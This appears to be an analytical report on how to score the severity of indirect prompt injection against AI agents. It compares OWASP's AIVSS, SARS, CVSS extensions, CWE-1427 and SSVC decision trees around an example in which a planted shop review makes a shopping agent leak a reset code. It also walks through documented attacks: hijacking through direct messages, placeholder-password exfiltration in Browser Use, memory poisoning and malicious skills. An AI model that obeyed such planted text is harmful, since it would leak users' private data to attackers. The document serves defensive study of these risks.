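In December 2025 OWASP asked contributors to the project which of its ten risk categories were the most severe. They put the manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions, the category closest to the review page, among the top three. Yet the worked example for that category has the lowest of the ten AIVSS scores. The comparison is imperfect because OWASP chose a mild scenario for the example, while the contributors were judging the whole category. Still, the survey, which OWASP calls an external check on the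 model, offers little support for the formula. OWASP also says the results justify a "weighted" approach, but the formula weights all ten factors equally.

### How safeguards change the score

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor" and adds to it for the agent's powers. The mitigation factor can take the result below that floor because it multiplies the whole sum. With strong mitigation, no score can exceed 6.7, so no flaw is rated high. For example, a flaw with a base score of 9.3 in an agent with an F of 7.5 scores 6.6. Even partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out a critical rating.

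OWASP never reduces a score by more than a third, on the grounds that no safeguard can remove all the risk added by the agent, but the factor also reduces the part of the score that comes from the flaw itself. In the example, the chatbot with strong safeguards gets 4.2, less than the 5.1 that the flaw scores without an agent. One could defend the wording by saying that the floor applies only before mitigation, but the chatbot's safeguards don't protect a human visitor who reads the same page.

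Assessors could also count one safeguard twice. Suppose the operator requires the user's approval before the shopping agent sends any mailbox contents elsewhere. The assessor might lower autonomy from 1 to 0, which gives a score of 8.2, or treat the approval as strong mitigation, which gives 5.8. Doing both gives 5.5. OWASP's procedure has no rule for which is right, and the choice determines whether the finding is rated high or medium.

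The opposite problem, double counting, arises with the agent's tools. OWASP tells assessors to base the losses in subsequent systems on everything a compromised agent can reach, and the same access then counts again in the tools factor. If an assessor had already raised the review page's base score to 8.0 because of the mailbox, the AIVSS score would be 9.5.

The framework's designers chose the mitigation values by agreement, not from measurements. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. New values could reduce the compression and change the ceiling, but stopping assessors from counting a safeguard or a tool twice would take clearer rules.

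### Repairing the flaw or restricting the agent

When the agent adds much more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw. It says a patch alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". The operator might limit the agent's tools, shorten its memory or require more human oversight.

This is good advice for the operator of the shopping agent, because an agent that cannot open the mailbox has no code to give away, even if the shop filters its reviews and an attacker puts the same paragraph on another site. The advice is useless to the shop, which controls only its own page. Filtering its reviews would stop this particular attack completely, but the formula does not reflect that benefit, because even a base score of 0 leaves the powerful agent at 7.3.

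A site owner could hardly calculate an AIVSS score, because OWASP expects the assessor to know the agent's design, goals, memory, tools and dependencies in detail. The assessor also has to enter the name of the AI system on OWASP's standard reporting form and choose one of ten categories, all of which describe failures of agents, so the shop would have to report the review page as a weakness in the shopping agent. The page would also have a different score for every kind of agent that visits it, so the shop could not publish one number.

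AIVSS makes more sense as a way for operators to assess their agents before deployment. OWASP suggests using the scores to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk, which then determines how much testing and approval it needs. It also recommends reassessing an agent whenever it gains a tool, a model or a store of memory. An operator who does this could decide against giving an agent mailbox access before any particular page becomes malicious, regardless of how the shop's flaw is scored.

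In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker spends several weeks feeding harmless-looking preferences into a marketing agent's long-term memory, including an instruction to trust websites whose addresses end in ".io". The agent later publishes a promotional article with links to the attacker's sites. CVSS could record the damage from the article, but none of its base metrics covers how long an agent remembers what it has read, which OWASP's persistence factor does. OWASP is also drafting a version of its method based on SSVC decision trees, to be used alongside the scores.

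### Whether AIVSS fits FIRST's rules for extensions

CVSS has a formal way to add metrics. In the version 4.0 user guide, FIRST invites industries to extend the standard for concerns such as privacy or car safety. An extension must not change the existing formulas, constants or definitions, and it must put any new metrics in a new group. It may change the final score, as long as the result starts from a CVSS score and stays between 0 and 10.

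AIVSS meets most of these conditions. It uses the CVSS base score unchanged, keeps its own ten factors separate and cannot produce a result above 10. Its threat multiplier has the same three levels as the CVSS metric for exploit maturity, but a different name and its own values, as FIRST requires. FIRST allows an extension to adjust a score in either direction, so a mitigated score may be lower than the CVSS base score.

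OWASP's instruction to count everything a compromised agent can reach is harder to reconcile with the rules, because FIRST wants assessors to stop at an outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. An assessor who followed OWASP would therefore read an existing CVSS metric more broadly than FIRST does, even though the metric's wording had not changed.

The reporting format would also need work. FIRST suggests putting an extension's abbreviated values on their own line, separate from the CVSS vector, and requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give both the vector and the score. OWASP's main text treats the final number as the primary result and the base score and factor total as optional supporting evidence, but its reporting form requires the CVSS vector and all ten ratings.

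Publishing the parts matters because very different findings can share a score. The review page scores 8.7 with the powerful shopping agent. A flaw with a base score of 8.0 in a modest agent, with F at 3.5, also scores 8.7. In the second case most of the score comes from the flaw, so a patch should come first, but readers can't tell that from the score alone.

FIRST's CVSS group advises people who write extensions and plans to list validated ones on its website, but it does not approve extensions. A place on that list would show that AIVSS follows the rules, but not that its ten factors predict harm.

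### Low CVSS scores for malicious skills

The faults in one formula do not settle whether CVSS needs an extra layer. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent skills, provides some evidence that it does. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. A malicious skill might instruct the agent to send private files to the skill's author.

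The researchers had a language model read each skill without running it. The model chose the values for a CVSS 4.0 vector, from which the standard method calculated the score. It also rated the skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of a new measure, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS):

- instruction fidelity risk: how easily free text can redirect the skill
- data gravity: how sensitive the data is
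- action irreversibility: how hard the effects are to undo
- blast radius: how far the harm can spread
- chain amplification: how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

The SARS formula multiplies data gravity and action irreversibility by 1.5 and the other three dimensions by 2, then divides the sum by 2.7 to give a score out of 10. The researchers chose these weights themselves. For the average memory-poisoning skill, equal weights would lower the score only from 6.65 to 6.59.

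The test set had 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. The SARS figures in the table come from applying the formula to the published average for each dimension.

| Problem found in the skill | Mean CVSS 4.0 score | SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.2 |
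| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.7 |

Four of the seven malicious categories, including prompt injection, have a mean CVSS score in the low band. Hossain and colleagues say data exposure and supply-chain attacks score low because the danger lies in the skill's instructions or arises only when the skill fetches other code. CVSS has no metric for how easily someone can hijack an agent with words.

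The low averages may be due as much to the model that chose the CVSS values as to CVSS itself. In May 2026, only 536 of the 1,299 evaluations on the project's public leaderboard had a CVSS score above zero. If the model also recorded no loss for some of the malicious skills in the test set, those zeros would lower the averages. CVSS allows an assessor to record a high loss of confidentiality when a skill sends away private files.

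The leaderboard also shows the opposite pattern at the top of the scale. Under CVSS, 164 skills scored high or critical, compared with 48 under SARS. A skill for controlling Windows desktops scored 10.0 under CVSS and 8.0 under SARS. An extra layer for agents therefore does not always raise the score.

The results depend heavily on the choice of model. On the test set, the share of skills rated vulnerable ranged from 35 to 95 per cent across four models, and mean SARS scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. The reported accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Hossain and colleagues report no false alarms among the harmless skills, which would mean a precision of 1, but they give a precision of 0.96.

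A malicious skill also differs from a flawed web page because it does what its author intended. It resembles malware more than a vulnerability, and CVSS is a standard for vulnerabilities. Low scores for such skills are therefore weak evidence that CVSS would underrate the shop's review page.

Like the AIVSS tools factor, SARS needs to account for thefts that require only reading and sending data. The SARS rubric gives an irreversibility rating of 0 to skills that only make GET requests, the type a browser sends to open a page. The shopping agent leaks the code in such a request, and nobody can take the code back from the attacker. With ratings of 3 for instruction risk, 3 for data, 0 for blast radius and 2 for chaining, the agent scores 5.4 if the request counts as read-only and 7.0 if it counts as irreversible.

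OWASP could copy Hossain and colleagues in publishing SARS and CVSS scores side by side instead of combining them. They keep the scores separate so that a reviewer can tell from a large gap whether the danger comes from the code or from the agent's behaviour. A site owner and an agent operator could then each look at the score they can do something about.

### Harms that CVSS 3.1 cannot express

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, modelled attacks on a hospital assistant that answers questions, retrieves patient records and calls outside services. They found that CVSS 3.1 had no direct way to represent floods of prompts that run up the cost of a service, agents and tools that call one another in endless loops, or traces of one customer's data that remain in a system shared with others. They had to approximate these with the ordinary exploitability metrics, which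 made different attacks look alike.

Many of Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack paths scored about 7.5. They attribute this partly to their own modelling choices, since they concentrated on network attacks and gave each goal a single high loss. They expect version 4.0 to suit such systems better, but have not yet rerun the analysis with it. None of the three gaps affects the review page, because a stolen reset code is an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

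Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each safeguard as a change to a particular CVSS metric, an alternative to OWASP's mitigation factor. Filtering the prompts raises attack complexity, stronger login checks raise the privileges required, and human approval of important actions makes user interaction necessary. When they strengthened every way of reaching the assistant's prompts, the exploitability of the prompt injection path fell from 3.89 to 1.62, which lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.3 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. The new values are still estimates, but readers can see which safeguard changed which metric and dispute it, whereas with a mitigation factor of 0.67 they see only a reduction in the whole score.

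## The view that the fault lies with the agent, not the page

The safeguards that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored all belong to the hospital assistant, and people who hold the third view would record the flaw there too. In the shop's case, the review page would keep its low score of 3.5, and the shopping agent would get its own high score for following a stranger's instructions.

### Why the page's score should stay low

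An attacker does not need the shop's site, because anyone can register a domain and publish the same paragraph there. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route for an attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and forums. Most of these channels work as their owners intended. Trail of Bits stole contact names and snippets of messages from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message, which the agent read when the owner asked for a summary. The firm warns that the same attack can affect any site that displays other people's text, including Reddit, GitHub and Wikipedia. Delivering a message is not a vulnerability in Instagram, and an agent that obeys the message is unsafe whatever one shop does about its reviews.

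The usual repair for text injection, encoding each review so that browsers display any markup as plain characters, would not help much either. It would stop an attacker from hiding the paragraph with styling, but the paragraph is plain text, so an agent could still read it. To go further, the shop would have to judge what each review means. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. A moderator might well approve a review that advises shoppers to check their latest mail from the shop before buying.

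A score that depended on visiting agents would also change for reasons outside the shop's control. When Claude Opus 4.5 was new, Anthropic tested it in a browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known injection techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 per cent of the time with improved safeguards. Newer models have since replaced it, but the comparison shows how much an agent maker can reduce successful attacks without any website changing. One update can also protect users on every page they visit, whereas site owners would have to repair their pages one by one.

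### The confused deputy

The theft of the reset code is an example of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which an attacker tricks a program into using special access that the attacker lacks. Neither the attacker nor the shop can open the user's mailbox, but the agent can, so the abused permission belongs to the agent.

Cross-site request forgery is an older, similar problem. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the cookie that proves the visitor has logged in. Banks began rejecting requests that did not start on their own pages, and browser makers restricted when cookies are sent between sites. Nobody tries to solve the problem by patching the malicious page. Trail of Bits describes its own cross-site data theft as functionally identical to this attack, because the agents it tested reused the user's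 cookies automatically.

David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should use ordinary software with fixed rules to limit the damage a confused model can do. David C cites a simple rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. The shopping agent would therefore lose access to the mailbox after reading a stranger's review.

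Trail of Bits proposes a more detailed rule that extends the same-origin policy to agents. The agent's software keeps a list of the sites whose content has entered the conversation.

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If it contains one site, the agent may send requests only to that site.
- If it contains several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

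With the shop's page in the conversation, the agent could neither fetch the mail nor open the attacker's address. But the rule would also block legitimate tasks. An agent that had compared rucksacks at two shops could not then order one, and the agent in the example could no longer track deliveries by mail while it shopped. The agent's maker and operator, not the shop, decide whether to adopt such a rule, and a higher score for the shop's page would not bring about that decision.

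### Who holds this view

Few organisations have stated this view as a rule for scoring severity. Agent makers mostly support it by treating defence as their own job. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, used the successful attacks to train a more resistant version, and released it to all Atlas users. Anthropic describes defending against attacks with training, classifiers that scan incoming content, and human testers. Neither company asks websites to repair anything. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need.

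In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, says that model developers, deployers and users share responsibility for the security of agents, but does not list site owners among them.

An agent maker can accept that security is its job and still reject a reported flaw. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it attacked because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maker agree on when to publish. If agent makers turn such reports away, assigning the fault to the agent may leave nobody with a severity score to act on.

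The CVE Program's AI working group offers more limited support. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from 1 October describe the group's draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive a CVE identifier. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves. This helps locate the fault within an AI product, but a shop's website is not part of the agent, and the minutes do not mention flawed pages. The group seems not to have published a final playbook.

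NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a similar distinction by comparing the model to a database. When an attacker sends hostile commands to a database through an application that doesn't check its input, the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application. In this analogy, the agent's software is the flawed application and the shop's page is only the source of the hostile input. NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it benefits from keeping them out of the catalogue, but the analogy fits the shopping agent well.

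### What CWE-1427 covers

Vulnerability records usually name the type of mistake behind a flaw, using a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The catalogue's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a mistake in how a product builds prompts from outside data that leaves the model unable to tell the developer's instructions from other people's input. The shop's page builds no prompts, so this weakness could only belong to the agent.

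Even so, the theft of the reset code may not fit the entry. CWE's guidance is to use the entry only if the core problem is a failure to neutralise input while building the prompt. In an indirect injection, the mistake may instead be that the product took text from a third party it should never have trusted. A developer would fix the first problem by handling the text more carefully and the second by keeping the text away from the agent's powers. CWE does not name an entry for the second problem, but one candidate is CWE-441, its entry for confused deputies, to which David C links.

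Thirty-two CVE records cite CWE-1427, though the count is rough. IBM published one of them in December 2026 for an operating system flaw that involves no language model. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe searches for program files.

In a November 2026 record, Amazon took responsibility for a flaw in its coding agent, Kiro Web. Amazon reported that crafted content could make the agent run an attacker's commands in a customer's development environment when it used certain models and repeated the content back to the user. Amazon fixed the flaw and scored it 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. Unlike the shop, Amazon knew what its agent could reach, and it recorded all the harm in Kiro Web itself and none in subsequent systems.

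### The Browser Use study

The May 2025 security study of Browser Use by Mudryi and colleagues shows which agent flaws get recorded and repaired. Browser Use is open-source software that lets a language model operate a browser, and it had more than 60,000 GitHub stars at the time. Mudryi and colleagues examined its code and reported two main flaws.

One flaw was in the allowlist, which restricts the agent to domains the operator chooses. A web address can include a username and password before the site's name. The software cut the address at the first colon and treated whatever came before it as the destination. An attacker could therefore put an approved domain where the username goes and send the agent somewhere else, including to services on the operator's own machine. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45.

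The other flaw was prompt injection. Browser Use kept passwords from the model by showing it placeholders and inserting the real values when the agent acted. The researchers wrote instructions in a GitHub issue, an ordinary discussion post, and asked the agent to read the issues there. The instructions were to visit the researchers' server and submit every placeholder, which the software would replace with the real passwords. Mudryi and colleagues scored this flaw 8.8, but it received no CVE identifier and they reported no repair.

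This is good evidence that the agent can be at fault when the page is not. GitHub had nothing to patch, because it displayed a user's post as it is meant to. But the two outcomes also show a practical weakness in this view. The faulty address check had a clear cause and a small fix, so it entered the catalogue and was gone in the next version, while the agent's obedience to planted text had no clear cause or small fix.

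Keller reported in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security firm Zafran, that the CVE working group was leaning towards distinguishing injections that merely get past a filter, which would generally receive no identifier, from those that expose personal data, which could receive one. The thefts of the password and the reset code would both seem to qualify.

Placing a flaw in the agent also does not settle its score. Assessors with access to the agent's code differed by more than five points on the allowlist flaw. Mudryi and colleagues gave it 9.3, and the values in GitHub's *ghsa-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) produce the same figure under the CVSS 3.1 formula. NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-47241* (2025) lists a score of 4.0 from MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. GitHub recorded an easy attack with a high loss of confidentiality, while MITRE recorded a difficult one with no such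 loss.

### Site owners already repair cross-site scripting

Critics of this view can point to cross-site scripting, where the browser runs the malicious script but people expect the site owner to fix the page. Trail of Bits compares text planted in other users' messages to a script stored on a page for later visitors.

The comparison is fair in that the shop knows which words on its page came from customers, while a browser or an agent receives them all from the same address. It is less fair about what the shop can do. As David C explains, browsers process scripts and data differently, so a site can reliably make a stranger's script harmless by encoding it, but no encoding does the same for an English sentence that a model can read.

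Site owners may soon have a partial equivalent. Chrome (2026) is experimenting with WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools directly to agents in the browser, and advises site owners on how to protect their users. A site can label a tool to warn that its output may contain untrusted content. Chrome (2026) also advises agent developers to mark that output clearly for the model and never to follow commands found in it. If the shop offered its reviews through such a tool without the label, it would have made a fixable mistake of its own. The label does not yet help with the text of ordinary pages.

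Opinions differ on how much responsibility this places on websites. Search Engine Journal read Chrome's advice as sharing responsibility between agent developers and tool developers. A blog post, *WebMCP hands publishers the liability. Nobody’s saying so*, objected that it moves liability from agent builders to publishers. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from W3C, the web's main standards body, leaves open where the standard's responsibility ends and the agent's begins.

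Critics can also reply that two parties can each have a flaw, as in the vulnerability chains that FIRST lets analysts score. That is a good reason for the shop not to ignore the report, but a weaker reason to raise the page's score, because each flaw can have its own number, as the two in Browser Use did.

### Whether a trusted page adds something

The most serious objection is that operators and users may trust the affected page more than they would an attacker's own page. An operator who puts the shop on an allowlist has approved everything on its pages, including the reviews. The user may also have sent the agent to the shop by name, which an attacker can't count on for a newly registered domain.

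Better agents could make this more important. At a W3C (2025) session on the security of agentic browsing, one participant suggested fixed limits on the sites where an agent may act. An attacker's own domain would fall outside such limits, so a flaw on an approved site would become one of the few ways to attack the agent. The rule from Trail of Bits has a similar effect. Suppose the user is logged in to the shop and a planted review tells the agent to copy her delivery address into a public review. The rule allows this because every request goes to the shop. The same instruction would fail on a page on the attacker's own domain because the agent could not contact the shop from there.

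Documented attacks can help to show whether the same paragraph reaches more agents, or persuades more of them, on a trusted site than on a page the attacker owns. If it does neither, a higher score would only penalise the shop for the agent's weakness. Otherwise, the shop's flaw gives the attacker an advantage that a new domain would not.

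## The view that decisions matter more than scores

The first three views all produce a severity score but differ on how to calculate it and which flaw to assign it to. Supporters of the fourth view would skip the score and go straight to the decisions that the shop and the operator have to make. A score of 3.5 or 8.7 does not determine whether the shop should filter its reviews this week or whether the operator should let its agents keep reading mail.

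The main method of this kind is SSVC, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of vulnerabilities. The assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, and a decision tree links each combination of answers to an action. CERT/CC publishes different trees for different parties. *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, for example, is for whoever writes the fix. It rests on the premise that fixing every known flaw will always take more resources than are available.

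### How an SSVC decision works

The version from CISA (2022), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has four decision points:

- exploitation: "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". A well-known method of attack counts as a public proof of concept, while "active" requires credible public reports of real attacks
- automatable: whether an attacker can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. One effective barrier is enough for a "no"
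- technical impact: "total" if the attacker gains full control of the software that contains the flaw, or all the information on that system, and otherwise "partial"
- mission and well-being: "low", "medium" or "high", depending on how much essential work relies on the software and how badly an attack could hurt people

There are four possible outcomes. "Track" means the flaw can wait for the normal update cycle. "Track*" has the same timetable but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for supervisors to get involved and for a faster repair. "Act" calls for the organisation's leaders to get involved and for a repair as soon as possible.

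The decision points allow 36 combinations. Half lead to Track, and only four lead to Act, all four of which involve active exploitation. Without active exploitation, a flaw can reach Attend at most, and only when the effect on mission and well-being is high.

### Two decisions about one attack

CISA wrote its decision tree for governments and critical infrastructure but invites any organisation to use it. Suppose the shop applies the tree to the review page, and a company that buys its stock through shopping agents applies it to those agents. Nobody has yet reported a real attack.

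| Decision point | The shop's review page | The company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept: anyone knows how to post a review | Public proof of concept: researchers have published similar attacks |
| Automatable | Yes: a script can open accounts and post text | No: the attacker cannot count on the model to obey |
| Technical impact | Partial: the attacker controls one paragraph | Total: the paragraph can direct whatever the agent does |
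| Mission and well-being | Low | High: the company cannot buy stock without the agents |
| **Outcome** | **Track** | **Attend** |

The shop can leave the filter as it is until its next round of updates, but the company should restrict its agents sooner. Changing the answer on automation for either one would not change the outcome. If credible reports of attacks appeared, the shop would move to Attend and the company would move to Act.

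The shop's result is low partly because technical impact covers only the component with the flaw. The stolen code could count in the shop's decision only through the effect on well-being, and CISA treats financial harm as minimal unless it is likely to bankrupt several people. The tree suits organisations better than individuals, because the same threshold would put a private person whose own agent reads her mail at Track, even though she might lose an account.

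Operators may find CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* more useful, a decision tree for organisations that run other people's software. Its outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle and Immediate, and one of its decision points is how exposed the system is. An agent that reads any web page has "open" exposure. If a proof of concept is public, the attack can't be reliably automated, and the effect on people and mission is low, the outcome is Scheduled. If the operator then requires approval before the agent sends anything from the mailbox, the exposure could fall to "controlled" and the outcome to Defer, which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines as not acting at present.

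CERT/CC counts a safeguard only if it reliably interrupts the attack. An allowlist that includes the shop would fail that test, because the malicious paragraph is on an approved page. This is a more precise way to credit a safeguard than multiplying a whole score by 0.67. It also fits prompt injection well, since the operator often has no patch to install.

### An agent flaw that CISA has assessed

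On 13 October 2026 GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and building software, published CVE-2026-96893 and released fixed versions. According to the record, filed under CWE-1427, a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands that appeared to come from other users. GitLab scored the flaw 7.3 (high) under CVSS 3.1.

A day later CISA recorded its own values: exploitation none, automatable no, technical impact total. In the 2022 tree, that combination leads to Track, or to Track* if the effect on mission is high. An organisation that follows CISA's tree would wait for its normal update instead of hurrying to repair the vulnerability because of the severity score.

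CISA's value for exploitation is debatable. Prompt injection is a well-known method, so it could count as a public proof of concept under CISA's definition. The outcome would then rise to Track* if the effect on mission is medium and to Attend if it is high. However, GitLab said only that the attack works "under certain conditions", so an attacker would still have to work out where to put the text, which supports CISA's value.

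CISA gave the same three values to flaws in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools and in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. Amazon scored the Strands flaw 9.2 under CVSS 4.0. The Context7 flaw could let an attacker steal credentials and delete files when an agent made a routine request. An organisation that uses all three products could rank the flaws only by how much it depends on each product.

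### A decision table for agents

CERT/CC has begun to combine SSVC with OWASP's AIVSS. The developer ahouseholder (2025) opened the *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* on 21 November 2025 and marked it as work in progress the following January. The introduction to CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is still a placeholder, but the decision table is complete. The table has no formula and does not use CVSS as an input. It has three decision points. The first is exploitation, with the same values as in CISA's tree, and the other two describe the agent.

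| Decision point | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic impact level | Copilot: heavily constrained, needs human oversight, cannot execute code | Specialist: considerable autonomy in a defined field, with powerful tools | Prime mover: broad autonomy, can direct other systems and change its own logic |
| Systemic impact | Contained: one user's data or a non-critical system | Significant: a major business function | Critical: the organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure |

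CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* has the operator work out the agentic impact level from three further ratings: the agent's power to act, how far its surroundings and memory shape its behaviour, and how predictable it is. Each rating combines four factors. The draft splits up the twelve factors because a single table for all of them would need 3¹², or 531,441, rows. CERT/CC recommends rating the whole agent at major updates rather than for every flaw.

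A shopping agent that acts with little supervision, remembers its user's tastes and sometimes behaves unexpectedly would count as a specialist. If a vulnerability has a public proof of concept and puts one user's mailbox at risk, the outcome is Scheduled, whether or not the operator restricts the agent to a copilot. For a company whose purchasing depends on such agents, the systemic impact is significant, and the same restriction lowers the outcome from Out-of-cycle to Scheduled.

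The draft has some of the problems of the AIVSS formula. Nineteen of the draft's 27 combinations lead to Out-of-cycle or Immediate, and only one leads to Defer. Real cases may not be spread evenly across the rows, but an operator of powerful agents would find little that could wait. The table also has no decision point for the flaw itself. Systemic impact describes what the agent can affect, so a paragraph that only changes which rucksack the agent recommends could get the same priority as one that makes the agent empty the mailbox.

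The factors are not settled either. In *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, ahouseholder proposed reducing them to ten, which included adding the right to execute code and dropping the agent's opacity. One open question is whether a new factor for access to critical systems would repeat systemic impact. If it did, operators would count the same access twice, as they can with OWASP's tools factor.

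### Why official bodies are rationing attention

The case for deciding without a score has grown stronger as the number of reported flaws has exceeded what people can score. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published 28,818 CVE entries in 2023 and 40,009 in 2024. The Hacker News (2026) reported that annual submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025.

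The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to aim to analyse every entry, adding details such as a severity score and the products affected. In April 2026, it announced that it would no longer try to analyse them all. Its analysts covered roughly 42,000 entries in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), but they were falling behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

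Since 15 April, NIST has automatically analysed an entry only if it meets one of three conditions:

- it appears in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV)
- it affects software that the federal government uses
- it affects software that a 2021 executive order, number 14028, defines as critical

NIST told ITPro that these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it accepts requests by email. A flaw in a small maker's shopping agent could easily meet none of the three criteria. Users would then depend on whatever score the maker or another organisation supplied.

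CISA made the larger change on 10 June 2026 with a binding directive to federal civilian agencies. *BOD 26-04* (CISA, 2026) bases repair deadlines on four factors rather than the CVSS score: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CISA's announcement (2026) also recommends this approach to other organisations.

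The full table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* has sixteen rows. The strictest outcome is a repair within three days plus a check for signs of a break-in. Suppose a federal agency ran both the review page and the shopping agent, and neither flaw was in the KEV catalogue:

| Flaw | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
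| Review page | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Review page, with a barrier to automation | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| Agent, if it counts as exposed | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| Agent, if it does not | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |

The GitLab flaw has the same values as the agent, so its deadline also depends on exposure. A GitLab administrator can determine exposure by checking whether outsiders can reach the server, but exposure is harder to determine for a browser agent. CERT/CC defines a system as publicly exposed if untrusted parties can reach it over a public network. An agent on an employee's laptop accepts no connections from strangers, but it reads text they have written. An agency that took the definition literally would repair the review page within 60 days and leave the agent until its next upgrade, even though the attacker gets into the mailbox through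 the agent.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, publicly defended this kind of rationing at two conferences in Las Vegas (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). "Not all vulnerabilities matter," Cerkovnik said at DEF CON, adding that the importance of those that do varies by organisation. At Black Hat the same week, she urged security leaders to prepare to convince their superiors that never patching a flaw can be an option. Her team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. GitHub, which can assign CVE identifiers, had already published more than 7,000 that year.

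### Whether assessors agree on scores

Evidence suggests that people score the same flaw inconsistently, which makes a shortage of analysts matter more. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, which Jafarikhah and colleagues cite, 68 per cent of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Participants were especially prone to mistakes on attack vector and privileges required. Disagreements between organisations, such as the 9.3 and 4.0 for Browser Use's allowlist flaw, therefore cannot all come from differences in what they know.

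Jafarikhah and colleagues tested whether language models could take over the scoring. They gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and asked for the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. They left out the CVE identifiers so that a model could not simply recall the published score. A useful baseline is to ignore the description and always pick the most common value for each metric.

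| Metric | Always picking the most common value | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Attack vector | 73% | 89% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% |

GPT-5 did best on every metric in the table except attack vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash led. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the pattern of errors suggests a limit that better models would not remove. The six models often failed on the same vulnerabilities, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the errors to descriptions that are ambiguous or lack context. The models were also graded against published values, which were assigned by inconsistent assessors.

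The weak results for scope and privileges matter for the review page because its CVSS 3.1 score depends on whether the harm crosses into another system and whether a free account counts as a privilege. The models tended to confuse low privileges with none. A model that scored the page from a two-line description would also have no information about the mailbox.

This evidence weakens the case for relying on exact scores, but it does not show that SSVC users would agree more often. They answer fewer questions and choose from fewer values, so they have fewer chances to disagree. But when they do disagree, a single answer can determine whether a federal agency has 14 days to fix a vulnerability or waits for the next upgrade.

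### Flaws that are dangerous in combination

Luke Stephens, who runs the security consultancy Haksec, wrote a blog post for the bug bounty platform HackerOne that makes a different case against ranking by score. Stephens once found three flaws in a web application in one afternoon. One made the server send requests to internal addresses, another leaked the names of internal machines, and the third was a cloud account with too many permissions. Scored separately, they were medium, low and informational, but together they gave Stephens credentials for the company's cloud systems.

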